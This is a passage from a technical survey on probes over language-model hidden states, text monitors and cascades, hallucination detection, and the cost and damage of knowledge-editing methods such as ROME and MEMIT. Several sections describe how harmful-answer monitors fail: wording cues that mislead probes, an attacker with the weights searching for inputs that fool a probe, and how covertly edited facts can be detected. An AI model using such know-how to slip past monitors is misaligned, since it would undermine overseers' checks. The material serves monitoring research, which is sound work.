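Here h₁ to h_L are the hidden states of the L tokens, z is their average, and w and b are the learned weights and offset. The probability that the text belongs to the target class is p = σ(s). For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters to learn.

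Fitting the probe lowers the error −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where the label y is 1 for the target class and 0 otherwise. The gradient of this error with respect to the probe's weights w is (p − y)z, where z is the probe's input. If "true" is the target class and the probe gives a statement a probability of 0.7, the update moves w towards z in proportion to 0.3 when the statement is true, and away from z in proportion to 0.7 when it is false.

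Guan and colleagues trained their probe on averaged hidden states, with 20,000 examples and 200 passes over the data. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, this training takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly as many as the 8-billion-parameter model uses to process four tokens. But McKenzie and colleagues report up to two hours of training on an A100, probably because some of their probes use every token's hidden state instead of one average.

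### Setting the threshold

To turn a score into an alarm, the developer has to set a threshold, which takes more labels. Guan and colleagues had just 51 safe answers for this. They chose thresholds that should have raised false alarms on 5% of safe answers, but on the test set, the probe on averaged hidden states raised them on 19.0%. A text monitor, a separate language model that reads the conversation, raised them on 5.6% with a threshold set on the same examples, so the small sample may not fully explain the probe's higher rate.

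Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, work out how many examples a firm promise requires. They use probes to stop agents whose attempts are likely to fail, and want to limit how many successful attempts they stop by mistake. The same calculation applies to a probe that should leave at least a share ρ of true statements unflagged. If the real share were only ρ, the chance that n independent true statements all passed would be ρⁿ. To make this promise with 95% confidence, the developer needs ρⁿ to be at most 0.05, and therefore

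n ≥ log 0.05 / log ρ

This gives 59 true statements for a promise of 95%, 149 for 98% and 299 for 99%. These minimums don't depend on how good the probe is, but they suffice only if it flags none of the statements. The statements must also be ones the developer hasn't used to train the probe or choose its threshold.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 2% of 100,000 statements are false, and a probe flags 80% of the false statements and 5% of the true ones, it flags 1,600 false statements and 4,900 true ones. About three quarters of its alarms are therefore mistaken.

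### What one reading costs

Guan and colleagues give formulas for how many operations each kind of monitor adds. H is the size of the hidden state, L the length of the text in tokens, and P the number of parameters in the text monitor. The last column uses H = 4,096, L = 1,000 and P = 8 billion.

| Monitor | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 2H | 8 thousand |
| Mean probe | LH + 2H | 4 million |
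| Rolling probe | 2LH + 2L | 8 million |
| Attention probe | 4LH + 5L | 16 million |
| Text monitor | 2PL | 16 trillion |

The rolling probe scores every token, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and takes the highest average. The attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight.

For long texts, a text monitor needs about 2P/H times as many operations as a mean probe, or 3.9 million times as many in this example. The length of the text cancels out. For the rolling probe, the ratio is about P/H. Guan and colleagues report a ratio of 760,000 between Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, and a probe on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This agrees with the formula, since the probed model's hidden states have 5,120 numbers.

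The probe loses some accuracy in exchange. On complete answers, the mean probe scored a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen safe one with probability 0.982 (the AUC), compared with 0.996 for Qwen3Guard. When the monitors had to flag answers that were still being written, the rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

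These compute figures leave out the monitored model's own forward pass. That is reasonable if the model is writing the answer anyway, but not if a developer wants to check a list of facts. Running a million statements of ten tokens each through an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or nearly two hours on an A6000. The total is still small, about the same as 1,500 MEMIT edits to a model of similar size, but the forward pass accounts for nearly all of it.

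If the text comes from another model, the advantage disappears, because the developer has to replay the text through the model that the probe was trained on. Replay through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct takes about eight times as many operations as reading the text with Qwen3Guard. Guan and colleagues also found the probes less reliable on replayed text. In their test of blocking flagged answers, a probe cut the success rate of attacks on a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model from 50.0% to 4.2%. That test used replay, so this large benefit was not measured in the set-up where probes need little computation.

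### Invented entities and hidden knowledge

Access to the model's activations might help most with invented facts, which are harder to recognise from their text than harmful answers because a made-up name can look exactly like a real one. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained classifiers on hidden states to mark invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. For labels, they used a language model with web search to check the entities in long answers and mark the tokens of any it found were fabricated. On Llama-3.3-70B, their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy.

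Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A program has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same, and computes how evenly they spread over the groups. An even spread suggests that the model is guessing. Generating five to ten answers per question takes about five to ten times as much compute as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this by training a probe to predict the semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. Only the training questions then need repeated answers, and nobody has to label them as right or wrong. Neither the original method nor the probe would catch a model that confidently repeats the same mistake, because its semantic entropy is low.

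In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold facts that their answers don't reveal. For each question, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and counted how often the correct answer scored higher. They scored the answers in two ways, using the probabilities the model gave them and using a probe on its hidden states. Across three open models, the probe did better by 40% on average. In some cases it ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

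This is a strong argument for developers to use probes to find out which facts a model holds, because even 1,000 attempts would have missed those facts. But part of the gap between the probe and the model's own probabilities may come from the probe's extra training on labelled answers.

Ruan and colleagues also found more information in hidden states than in visible behaviour. They compared their probes with a classifier that used only easily computed statistics, such as answer length, token probabilities and error messages. When set to preserve at least 95% of successful attempts, the probes saved 41.6% of the computation in one shopping environment, and the classifier saved 9.9%. Adding the statistics to the probe brought no further gain. A full text monitor would have been a stronger baseline.

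### Detecting edited facts

Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether an earlier owner edited it. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a classifier can tell edited facts from those learned in training. The experiments cover GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with 1,000 edits for each combination of model, editing method and dataset, and keep only the edits that worked on a paraphrased prompt. The classifier receives the last token's final-layer hidden state and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It uses AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is therefore slightly more complex than a linear probe.

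Training used 126 examples, half of them edited. The results for GPT-J, given as F1 scores in per cent (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), were:

| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |
| No edits (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 |

More data helped little. For MEMIT on zsRE, the classifier reached 85.4% with 50 examples and 87.2% with 300, using only the output probabilities.

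ROME and MEMIT edits are easy to detect because they raise the probability of the new object above what is normal for facts learned in training. Detection from the output probabilities alone scored 96.4% for ROME on zsRE. MALMEN's edits change the probabilities less and are harder to detect. Edits from a method that caps how far a token's probability can rise, as the first stage of EtCon does, would presumably be harder still.

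Labels are easy to produce because anyone can edit a copy of the original model and will know which facts they changed. A classifier trained on these labels also works on fine-tuned versions of the model. For ROME edits to an instruction-tuned GPT-2 XL, it scored 95%, compared with 96.6% on the original model. It failed on MALMEN edits when the test facts came from a different dataset than the training facts. After training on zsRE, it scored 25.9% on CounterFact for GPT-J and 6.8% for GPT-2 XL. The experiments also assume that the user knows which editor the previous owner used.

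Scores on balanced test sets overstate how well a detector would work when searching a whole model. If half the test set was edited, the 88.7% score for MEMIT edits means the classifier found 89.8% of edited facts and wrongly flagged about 12.6% of unedited ones. At those rates, among 100,000 facts with 1,000 edits, it would find 898 edits and wrongly flag about 12,500 unedited facts. It could shorten the list of facts to check more closely, but couldn't prove that a particular fact was edited.

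### Passing doubtful cases to a larger monitor

One way to deal with false alarms is a cascade, which runs a probe on every conversation and a text monitor only on the doubtful ones. McKenzie and colleagues rank all conversations by probe score, send a chosen percentage from the middle of the ranking to the text monitor, and average the two scores for the conversations they send. They choose by rank instead of taking scores near 0.5 because the probe's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

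The cascade performed as well as a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B monitor while sending that monitor only 40% of the conversations. Since the probe uses negligible compute, this cuts total compute by a factor of 2.5. That reduction, at equal accuracy, is far smaller than the factor of a million between a probe and a text monitor. Some text monitors that were worse than the probe on their own still improved its results, apparently because they made different mistakes. Adding the probe did not improve the accuracy of the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

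McKenzie and colleagues consider the probe too weak to use alone where false alarms go straight to users. When 1% of low-stakes conversations were falsely flagged, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%.

Oldfield and colleagues build a cascade into the probe. They start from a trained linear probe and add a term for products of pairs of numbers in z, then one for products of three, and so on. They train each new term while keeping the earlier ones fixed, so the program can stop after any term. It stops as soon as the probability is clearly high or clearly low.

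For a hidden state z of 4,096 numbers, giving every pair of numbers its own weight would take 16.8 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead compute R weighted sums of z, square them and add the squares using learned coefficients, which takes about 262,000 weights when R = 64. On a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over linear probes for certain kinds of harm in some models. Most inputs left the cascade early, so it used only slightly more computation on average than a linear probe, and it never has to run a second language model.

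### When the labels pay for themselves

A probe saves computation only after it has made up for the cost of its training data. Ruan and colleagues give the break-even point as

N = C_data / (s·C̄ − C_mon)

C_data is the one-time cost of collecting examples, extracting activations and fitting the probe. C̄ is the average cost of one use without the probe, s is the fraction of that cost the probe saves, and C_mon is the cost of running the probe. If C_mon is greater than s·C̄, each use of the probe costs more than it saves, so C_data is never recovered.

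In their experiments, each combination of model and environment had 800 attempts. If recovering the activations takes as much computation as generating the attempts, C_data is about 1,600·C̄. With Qwen-2.5-7B in a crafting game, the probe saved 60.2% of the computation, so it would break even after about 2,700 further attempts, ignoring C_mon. In a harder environment, where a smaller model supplied 477 attempts, the probe saved 2.4% and would break even after nearly 40,000 further attempts.

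The formula counts computation but not lost results. The 60.2% saving came with a target of keeping 90% of successful attempts, so the probe could stop up to a tenth of them. The formula also needs a realistic value for C_mon. Ruan and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common serving program, writes the hidden states to shared storage and can do so only with another optimisation turned off. They didn't measure the resulting delay.

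For facts, a probe usually saves compute that some other check would use. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter text monitor reads every answer from a model of the same size, and a cascade that runs the probe first cuts this to 40% of answers. This saves an average of 0.6 passes per answer. Extracting activations from 20,000 training answers of the same length takes 20,000 passes, so the probe breaks even after about 33,000 answers, which a busy service reaches quickly.

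This assumes that the labels are free. At the roughly $4 per answer that Chen and colleagues estimated for human fact-checking, labelling 20,000 answers costs $80,000. On a 1,000-token answer, the cascade saves 0.4 seconds of A6000 time, worth about 0.03 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The developer would need nearly 300 million such answers to recover the cost of the labels. Training a probe on human labels makes sense if it replaces further human checks or finds errors that a text monitor would miss, but hardly to save GPU time.

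### New domains, surface cues and closed models

One probe can cover every fact only if it learned truth, rather than something that happened to go with truth in its training examples. McKenzie and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed that an earlier truth probe failed simple tests of generalisation. A probe that has learned which statements are true should reverse its answer when "not" is added to a statement, and this one did not do so reliably. Other studies have found better transfer, but a developer still has to test each new domain, and m doesn't count the labels those tests need.

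Wording can mislead the high-stakes probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a request about "responsible money laundering" because of the ethical wording. They had filtered the training data for such giveaway words, but evidently some remained. A familiar name or a confident tone could mislead a truth probe in a similar way.

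Examples from the new setting can restore some of a probe's lost performance. As few as 32 labelled conversations improved the high-stakes probe, and with more, it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Ruan and colleagues advise updating the probe and its thresholds when the inputs change, and possibly choosing a different layer.

Finally, the probes in this section need access to the model's hidden states, except for a detector of ROME edits, which could work from token probabilities. A company can build probes into the model it serves, but its customers usually receive only text and sometimes a few token probabilities. Access also creates a risk, since an attacker with a copy of the weights can search for inputs that mislead the probe.

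### Asking the model instead

A probe scores statements that somebody supplies, so it can't list what a model holds. The direct way to get such a list is to ask the model. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 million triples extracted from GPT-4.1 this way. A program asks the model for triples about one entity, then does the same for each new entity that appears among the objects, and so on. Afterwards it merges different names for the same thing. The extraction cost $14,000, or 0.014 cents per triple, and needed neither the weights nor a list of questions.

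Scoring one ten-token statement with a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 0.007 seconds on an A6000, including the model's own pass. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, this costs 0.0005 cents, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a GPTKB triple. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and GPT-4.1's price includes the provider's margin. Both costs are small enough that a developer would choose between the methods based on purpose. Asking the model for facts finds ones that nobody thought to test, but the resulting list includes the model's errors as well as its knowledge, and misses any facts that the model holds but doesn't produce.

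The two methods can work together on an open model. As the model writes out its triples, a probe can score each one from the hidden states already computed, and the developer can check the doubtful ones first. Only OpenAI could do this with GPT-4.1.

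## Does a fact have to be located first?

Before editing a model's weights, a developer has to decide which layer to change. Meng and colleagues based this choice for ROME on causal tracing, an experiment meant to find where a model recalls a fact. They reasoned that an edit should work best where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time and found almost no connection between the layers tracing identifies and the layers where edits succeed. If they are right, locating each fact adds computation without improving the edit.

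### Causal tracing, run by run

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To trace this fact, a program goes through four steps.

1. It runs the prompt normally and saves the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. It runs the prompt again, but adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The model loses most of its information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
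3. It repeats the noisy run, but at one token and one layer it puts back the hidden state saved in step 1. The later layers then compute as usual. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that state contributes.
4. It repeats step 3 for every token and every layer, and the whole procedure for several samples of noise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, using ten noise samples per text. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Among the subject's tokens, restoring the last one's hidden state raised this probability the most, by an average of 8.7 percentage points around layer 15 of 48.

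They also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to find out which part of a layer was responsible. Restoring a single layer's MLP output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The best window, centred on layer 17, brought the probability back to 15.0%. The trace therefore identifies a region about ten layers wide, whereas ROME edits one layer.

With S noise samples, L layers and T tokens, tracing takes about S × L × T restored runs. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, ten noise samples and a ten-token prompt require 10 × 48 × 10 = 4,800 runs for one fact and one type of component. Tracing hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs takes 14,400 runs in total. Restoring a window of ten layers doesn't change the count, because each window position still needs one run.

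Each run over ten tokens takes 20P operations, so 4,800 runs take 96,000P, more than four times as much as ROME's search for a value. At the speed estimated earlier for an A6000, this takes about six seconds per fact. A program could roughly halve that time by reusing the lower layers' values from the noisy run, since restoring a state at one layer doesn't change the layers below it.

Tracing only the last subject token would reduce the count to 480 runs and would usually find the important states, but Meng and colleagues show exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token is in "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" hardly helps.

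### Cheaper estimates of the same effects

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient of the output score

If an activation is 2 in one run and 5 in the other, and the gradient is −0.1, the estimated effect is −0.3. Each run takes one forward pass, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so the total is three passes however many components there are.

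This saves the most computation when the components are small. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens, and patching each one separately would take as many forward passes.

The estimate is a linear approximation, and Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which it misses important components. One is when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention weight is σ(8), or 0.9997, and patching would change the 8 to −2. The weight would fall by 0.88, but the gradient at 8 is so small that the estimated fall is 0.003. Their refined method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less additional compute than two forward passes.

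The other situation is when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is +1. A 10% error in the indirect effect turns the −9 into −9.9 and the total into +0.1, so a component that matters looks negligible. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

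Kramár and colleagues recommend using exact patching to check the components that the estimate ranks highest. This removes false positives but misses any component that the estimate ranks too low. They also provide a test that patches random groups of the remaining components and puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

Knowledge neurons, a method from 2022, uses integrated gradients to find the individual MLP neurons behind a fact. It scales a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. With 20 steps and one layer at a time, a 48-layer model needs 960 forward and 960 backward passes per prompt. The method then edits the weights of the neurons it found. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, its edits had an efficacy of 28.7%, barely above the unedited model's 22.2%.

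The following table compares the methods for one ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The figures for attribution patching and AtP* assume a single noise sample.

| Method | Passes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, every token | 4,800 forward | 96,000P |
| Causal tracing, last subject token | 480 forward | 9,600P |
| Knowledge neurons, 20 steps | 960 forward, 960 backward | 38,400P |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 60P |
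| AtP* | Under 4 forward, 49 backward | Under 1,060P |
| ROME's search for a value | (for comparison) | 21,600P |

However, the low-compute estimates may be the wrong tool for choosing a layer to edit. ROME's traces restore whole layers, and Kramár and colleagues doubt that the linear approximation holds for whole layers or windows of layers, because replacing so much at once changes the network's behaviour more. When prompts are short, there are also few enough layers to patch each one exactly.

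### Correcting the estimates with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, a method meant to reduce the error of attribution patching while keeping most of its speed. It builds on the paper's finding that, on a given prompt, attribution patching tends to be wrong in the same direction for many components. Guided-AP patches a small sample of components exactly and takes the median error. It then uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates, and shifts all the unchecked estimates by the median error.

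They tested it on the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer. On prompts that ask for a fact, the average error was 26% lower than when they spent the same time checking only the largest estimates. It took 1.3 seconds per layer, and the remaining errors added up to 1.2% of the total effect. Checking only the largest estimates took 5,664 measurements and 21.8 seconds per layer to reduce the remaining errors to 1% of the total effect.

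The errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so a developer can measure them on some prompts and correct the averages on others. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this correction cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues project that, where the correction helps, it saves more computation than the measurements use after 500 to 2,700 prompts. In one of the models, the correction made the averages 52% worse on a different task, identifying which of two people a sentence refers to.

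### Reading a circuit takes hours

These methods produce scores, but a person still has to work out what the high-scoring components do together. Interpretability researchers call such a group a circuit. Anthropic traced circuits in one of its own models for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and estimated that understanding each one takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

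At three hours each, circuits for 1,000 facts would take 3,000 hours of skilled work, while an A6000 could run the causal traces for one type of component in under two hours. Guided-AP speeds up the measurements, but a person still has to interpret them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee that the selected components together reproduce the behaviour.

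An editing method such as ROME avoids these hours of work because it needs only a layer number, which a program can read off the averaged traces. The hours matter to someone who wants to explain how the model recalls a fact, for instance to judge whether it would still recall the fact in an unusual context.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five layers at a time, and then used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers between the first and the last. For every fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when the layer was restored, and how well an edit there succeeded. Edit success was the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest rise possible.

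At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between how strongly a fact was traced to the layer and how well editing it there worked was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation would be positive if edits worked best where a fact is stored. Many facts had their strongest traces well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, and the edits still worked.

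Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing result, which indicates where a particular fact is stored, raised this only to 94.8%.

One weakness of this test is that nearly every edit succeeded. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. But the result also held for success on paraphrases and damage to neighbouring facts, and for GPT-2 XL and the zsRE questions.

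The result also held for other kinds of edit. Hase and colleagues tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and replacing it with what the model outputs when noise hides the subject. They also tried editing the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, which closely resembles what a restored run does. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

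They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and that training happens to put it in some of them. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly proposed that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, there is no reason to expect the best layer to edit to differ from fact to fact.

The remaining case for tracing rests on averages across facts. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at many layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token, and success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to the peak of the MLP traces. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the right token. Their evidence counts against tracing each fact before editing it, but bears less on tracing a sample of facts once to find a promising region. It also comes from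 models of at most 6 billion parameters and short English prompts.

### The old answer and the new one

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* gives a reason why tracing might mislead an editor. When an edit changes "Kuala Lumpur" to "Singapore", restoring hidden states shows where the model recalls "Kuala Lumpur". But the probability of "Singapore" is close to zero in every run, so the same experiment can't show what would make the model output it.

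The paper follows both answers through the layers instead. A program takes the hidden state at each layer, applies the model's final output step to it as if it were the last layer, and notes the rank of each answer among all possible next tokens. This takes one forward pass per prompt plus the extra output steps. Averaged over 10,000 prompts in LLaMA-7B, the ranks followed this pattern:

- In the low layers, at the last subject token, the old answer climbed while the new one hardly moved.
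- In the middle layers, at the end of the prompt, both answers climbed.
- In the early part of the high layers, the old answer became more probable and the new one fell back.

JEEP, the method built on this result, therefore edits both the low and high layers. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-7B, its combined score was 85.9. Editing only the low layers, as MEMIT does, gave 84.1, and editing only the high layers gave 66.3.

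The comparison supports the idea that tracing the old answer misses something useful, but the gain is only 1.8 points. JEEP also has to find two value vectors per fact and edit more layers, each with its own covariance matrix. The two sets of edits can interfere with each other. Optimising them separately instead of together lowered the score to 83.3, below the score for editing the low layers alone.

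### Choosing the layers once per model

Most editing methods use the same layers for every fact, so tracing is part of the set-up cost S, although published times per edit don't include it. Tracing MLP outputs for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL requires running about 48 million tokens through the model, slightly more than the 44 million in the standard sample for one covariance matrix. Spread over 10,000 edits, this adds 9,600P operations per edit, less than half of what ROME's search takes. For a developer editing only twenty facts, tracing would take over 200 times as much computation as ROME's searches for the twenty values.

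A developer can skip the search for a layer by taking the number from a published paper, but only if that number suits the new model. Meng and colleagues traced models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters and found strong MLP effects at the last subject token in all of them, but the effects peaked at different layers. Attention in the first layers played a larger part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. A published layer number therefore seems to give only the general region to edit in a similar transformer.

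Some researchers therefore repeat the tracing for each model. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a new trace of a two-layer toy transformer. The MLP in the first layer had the larger effect, so the edits were made there.

The alternative is to try edits at different layers and keep the layer that scores best. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) does this for Mamba, an architecture without attention. It compares ROME's performance across the layers for three kinds of weight matrix in Mamba-2.8b, and for one kind in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. A layer number from GPT-J would be of little use for Mamba, which doesn't have the same matrices.

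Such a sweep needn't take much longer than tracing. Editing 100 facts at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers takes 4,800 edits, or 2 hours 40 minutes at two seconds each, compared with about 1 hour 40 minutes for tracing 1,000 facts. Testing only nine layers, as Hase and colleagues did, would take half an hour. The sweep also requires a covariance matrix for each layer, but one pass over the text can produce them all.

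Its main advantage is that it measures what the developer wants to know. The scores should cover paraphrases and neighbouring facts, because efficacy alone is near its maximum at almost every layer and would hardly distinguish one layer from another.

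## How cost and damage grow with the number of facts

Once a developer has chosen the layers to edit, the work of adding facts usually grows in proportion to their number, so a trial with a hundred facts gives a good estimate of the work needed for more. A small trial is a poor guide to the model's quality after editing, which includes how many edits it still recalls and how well it does everything else. Quality can hold steady for hundreds of facts and then drop quickly.

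### The work of making N edits

MEMIT runs a separate gradient search for every fact, which makes its running time nearly linear in N. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, timed it on one H800 GPU:

| Facts in the batch | Total seconds | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 637 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 57,822 | 5.8 |

One search took 5.59 seconds, so 10,000 searches take about 55,900 seconds, or 97% of the total time for the largest batch. The rest, mainly computing the keys and solving for the weight change, took about 1,900 seconds.

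The solving step stays small because the matrix that MEMIT inverts has d_k rows and columns, regardless of the number of facts. In Llama-2-7B, d_k is 11,008. Each additional fact only adds one product kkᵀ to that matrix, which takes about 2.4 × 10⁸ operations per layer, or ten microseconds on an A6000 at the speed estimated earlier.

At 5.8 seconds each, a million facts would take 67 days on one H800 and cost about $4,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The searches are independent, so 67 GPUs could finish them in about a day for the same cost.

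The single edit in the first row took almost 17 seconds more than its search. If MEMIT repeated that extra work for every batch, 10,000 edits made one at a time would take 62 hours instead of 16. The added time is probably smaller, since MEMIT took 7.8 seconds per edit in the EtCon timings, where edits were made one after another. Some of the 17 seconds may be spent loading files, which happens only once.

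Computing time also grows linearly for methods that don't run a search for each fact, but each fact takes much less of it. When Li and colleagues tested RLEdit, each of 8,000 edits took 0.22 seconds, including a share of the time spent training the hypernetwork, compared with 6.1 seconds for MEMIT. UltraEdit's two passes over a ten-token request take 40 operations per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a million such edits would take a little over three hours of arithmetic on an A6000.

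### Memories that grow with N

Methods that store each fact separately also search a longer list at every query as N grows, so r in the cost equation rises. For GRACE, comparing a question with a million keys of 4,096 numbers each would take about 8 billion operations, half of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process one token.

MEMOIR, a method from Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, needs a smaller record per fact. It places a second matrix, initially all zeros, beside the second MLP matrix of one layer. To store a fact in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it takes these steps:

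1. It averages the activations entering the layer over the tokens of the edit prompt, and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts.
2. It picks the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 numbers. A fixed shuffle turns their positions into a list of columns, called a mask.
3. It trains only those columns of the new matrix until the model gives the new answer, and saves the mask.

For each later question, MEMOIR computes a mask in the same way and finds the stored mask that shares the most columns with it. If the overlap is above a threshold, MEMOIR adds the output of the new matrix, using only the columns in the stored mask. Otherwise, it uses the original model alone. A paraphrase tends to activate the same numbers as the edit prompt, so MEMOIR usually finds the right mask for it.

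The new matrix stays the same size, but the list of masks grows. Each mask takes 14,336 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, so a million masks take up 1.8 GB. A processor that handles 64 bits at a time needs 224 steps to compare two masks and 224 million to search a million of them. That is still far fewer than the 16 billion operations needed for one token.

### From gradual decline to collapse

Loss of quality as edits accumulate was first a problem for ROME. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME to write four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time. No subject appeared twice in a set, so no edit was meant to replace another. During editing, they tested new edits, earlier edits and the models' performance on four language tasks, such as telling whether a film review is positive.

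The damage came in two phases. At first, nearly every new edit worked, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, gave more wrong answers about neighbouring subjects and did worse on the language tasks. Then a single edit made it lose almost all earlier edits and fail at every task, and new edits soon stopped working. This collapse happened after as few as 100 edits in some sets and as many as 1,000 in others.

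Gupta and colleagues call these "disabling edits". On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did, so a program could catch one by measuring the size of each change before applying it. MEMIT went through the same two phases as ROME.

Fine-tuning the same layer, with a limit on how far the weights could move, made the model lose earlier facts much faster than ROME did. MEND made it lose them almost at once.

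### Why facts with similar keys interfere

Gradual loss follows from the way a matrix stores facts. Suppose that two facts have keys of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9. (Keys pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and keys at right angles have 0.) An editor writes the first fact so that key 1 changes the layer's output by r₁. It then writes the second so that key 2 changes the output by r₂, without taking key 1 into account. The change for key 1 is now

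(1 − 0.9²)r₁ + 0.9r₂ = 0.19r₁ + 0.9r₂

The second fact has almost replaced the first.

Smaller overlaps between keys add up over many edits. Dai and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.05 between the keys of different CounterFact facts in Llama-2-7B. At that overlap, each later edit adds about 5% of its own change to the output for key 1. If these additions point in random directions, n of them add up to 0.05√n times the size of the original edit, so the disturbance is as large as that edit after 400 edits. This estimate is rough because ROME weights the overlap by C⁻¹, but it shows how a model can lose a fact that no single edit contradicted.

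Solving for both facts together, as MEMIT does in a batch, avoids the overwriting but not the interference. The output for fact i becomes a mixture of all the wanted changes, Σβᵢⱼrⱼ, with

βᵢⱼ = kⱼᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹kᵢ

If λC is the identity matrix and two keys are at right angles, each gets half of its own change and none of the other's. With a similarity of 0.9, fact 1 gets 0.37r₁ + 0.28r₂, so the update barely separates the two facts.

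The editor could fit both values exactly, but this requires a larger change to the weights. Because the two keys differ so little, the part of the change that separates the facts must be 3.2 times as large as for keys at right angles. There is therefore a trade-off between interference and the size of the weight change.

A matrix with d_k columns can return exact values for at most d_k independent keys, where d_k is 11,008 in Llama-2-7B and 14,336 in Llama-3-8B. A batch of 10,000 facts nearly reaches this limit in one layer of Llama-2-7B. The model can still recall more facts than the limit, because the right answer only has to be more probable than the alternatives and because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers.

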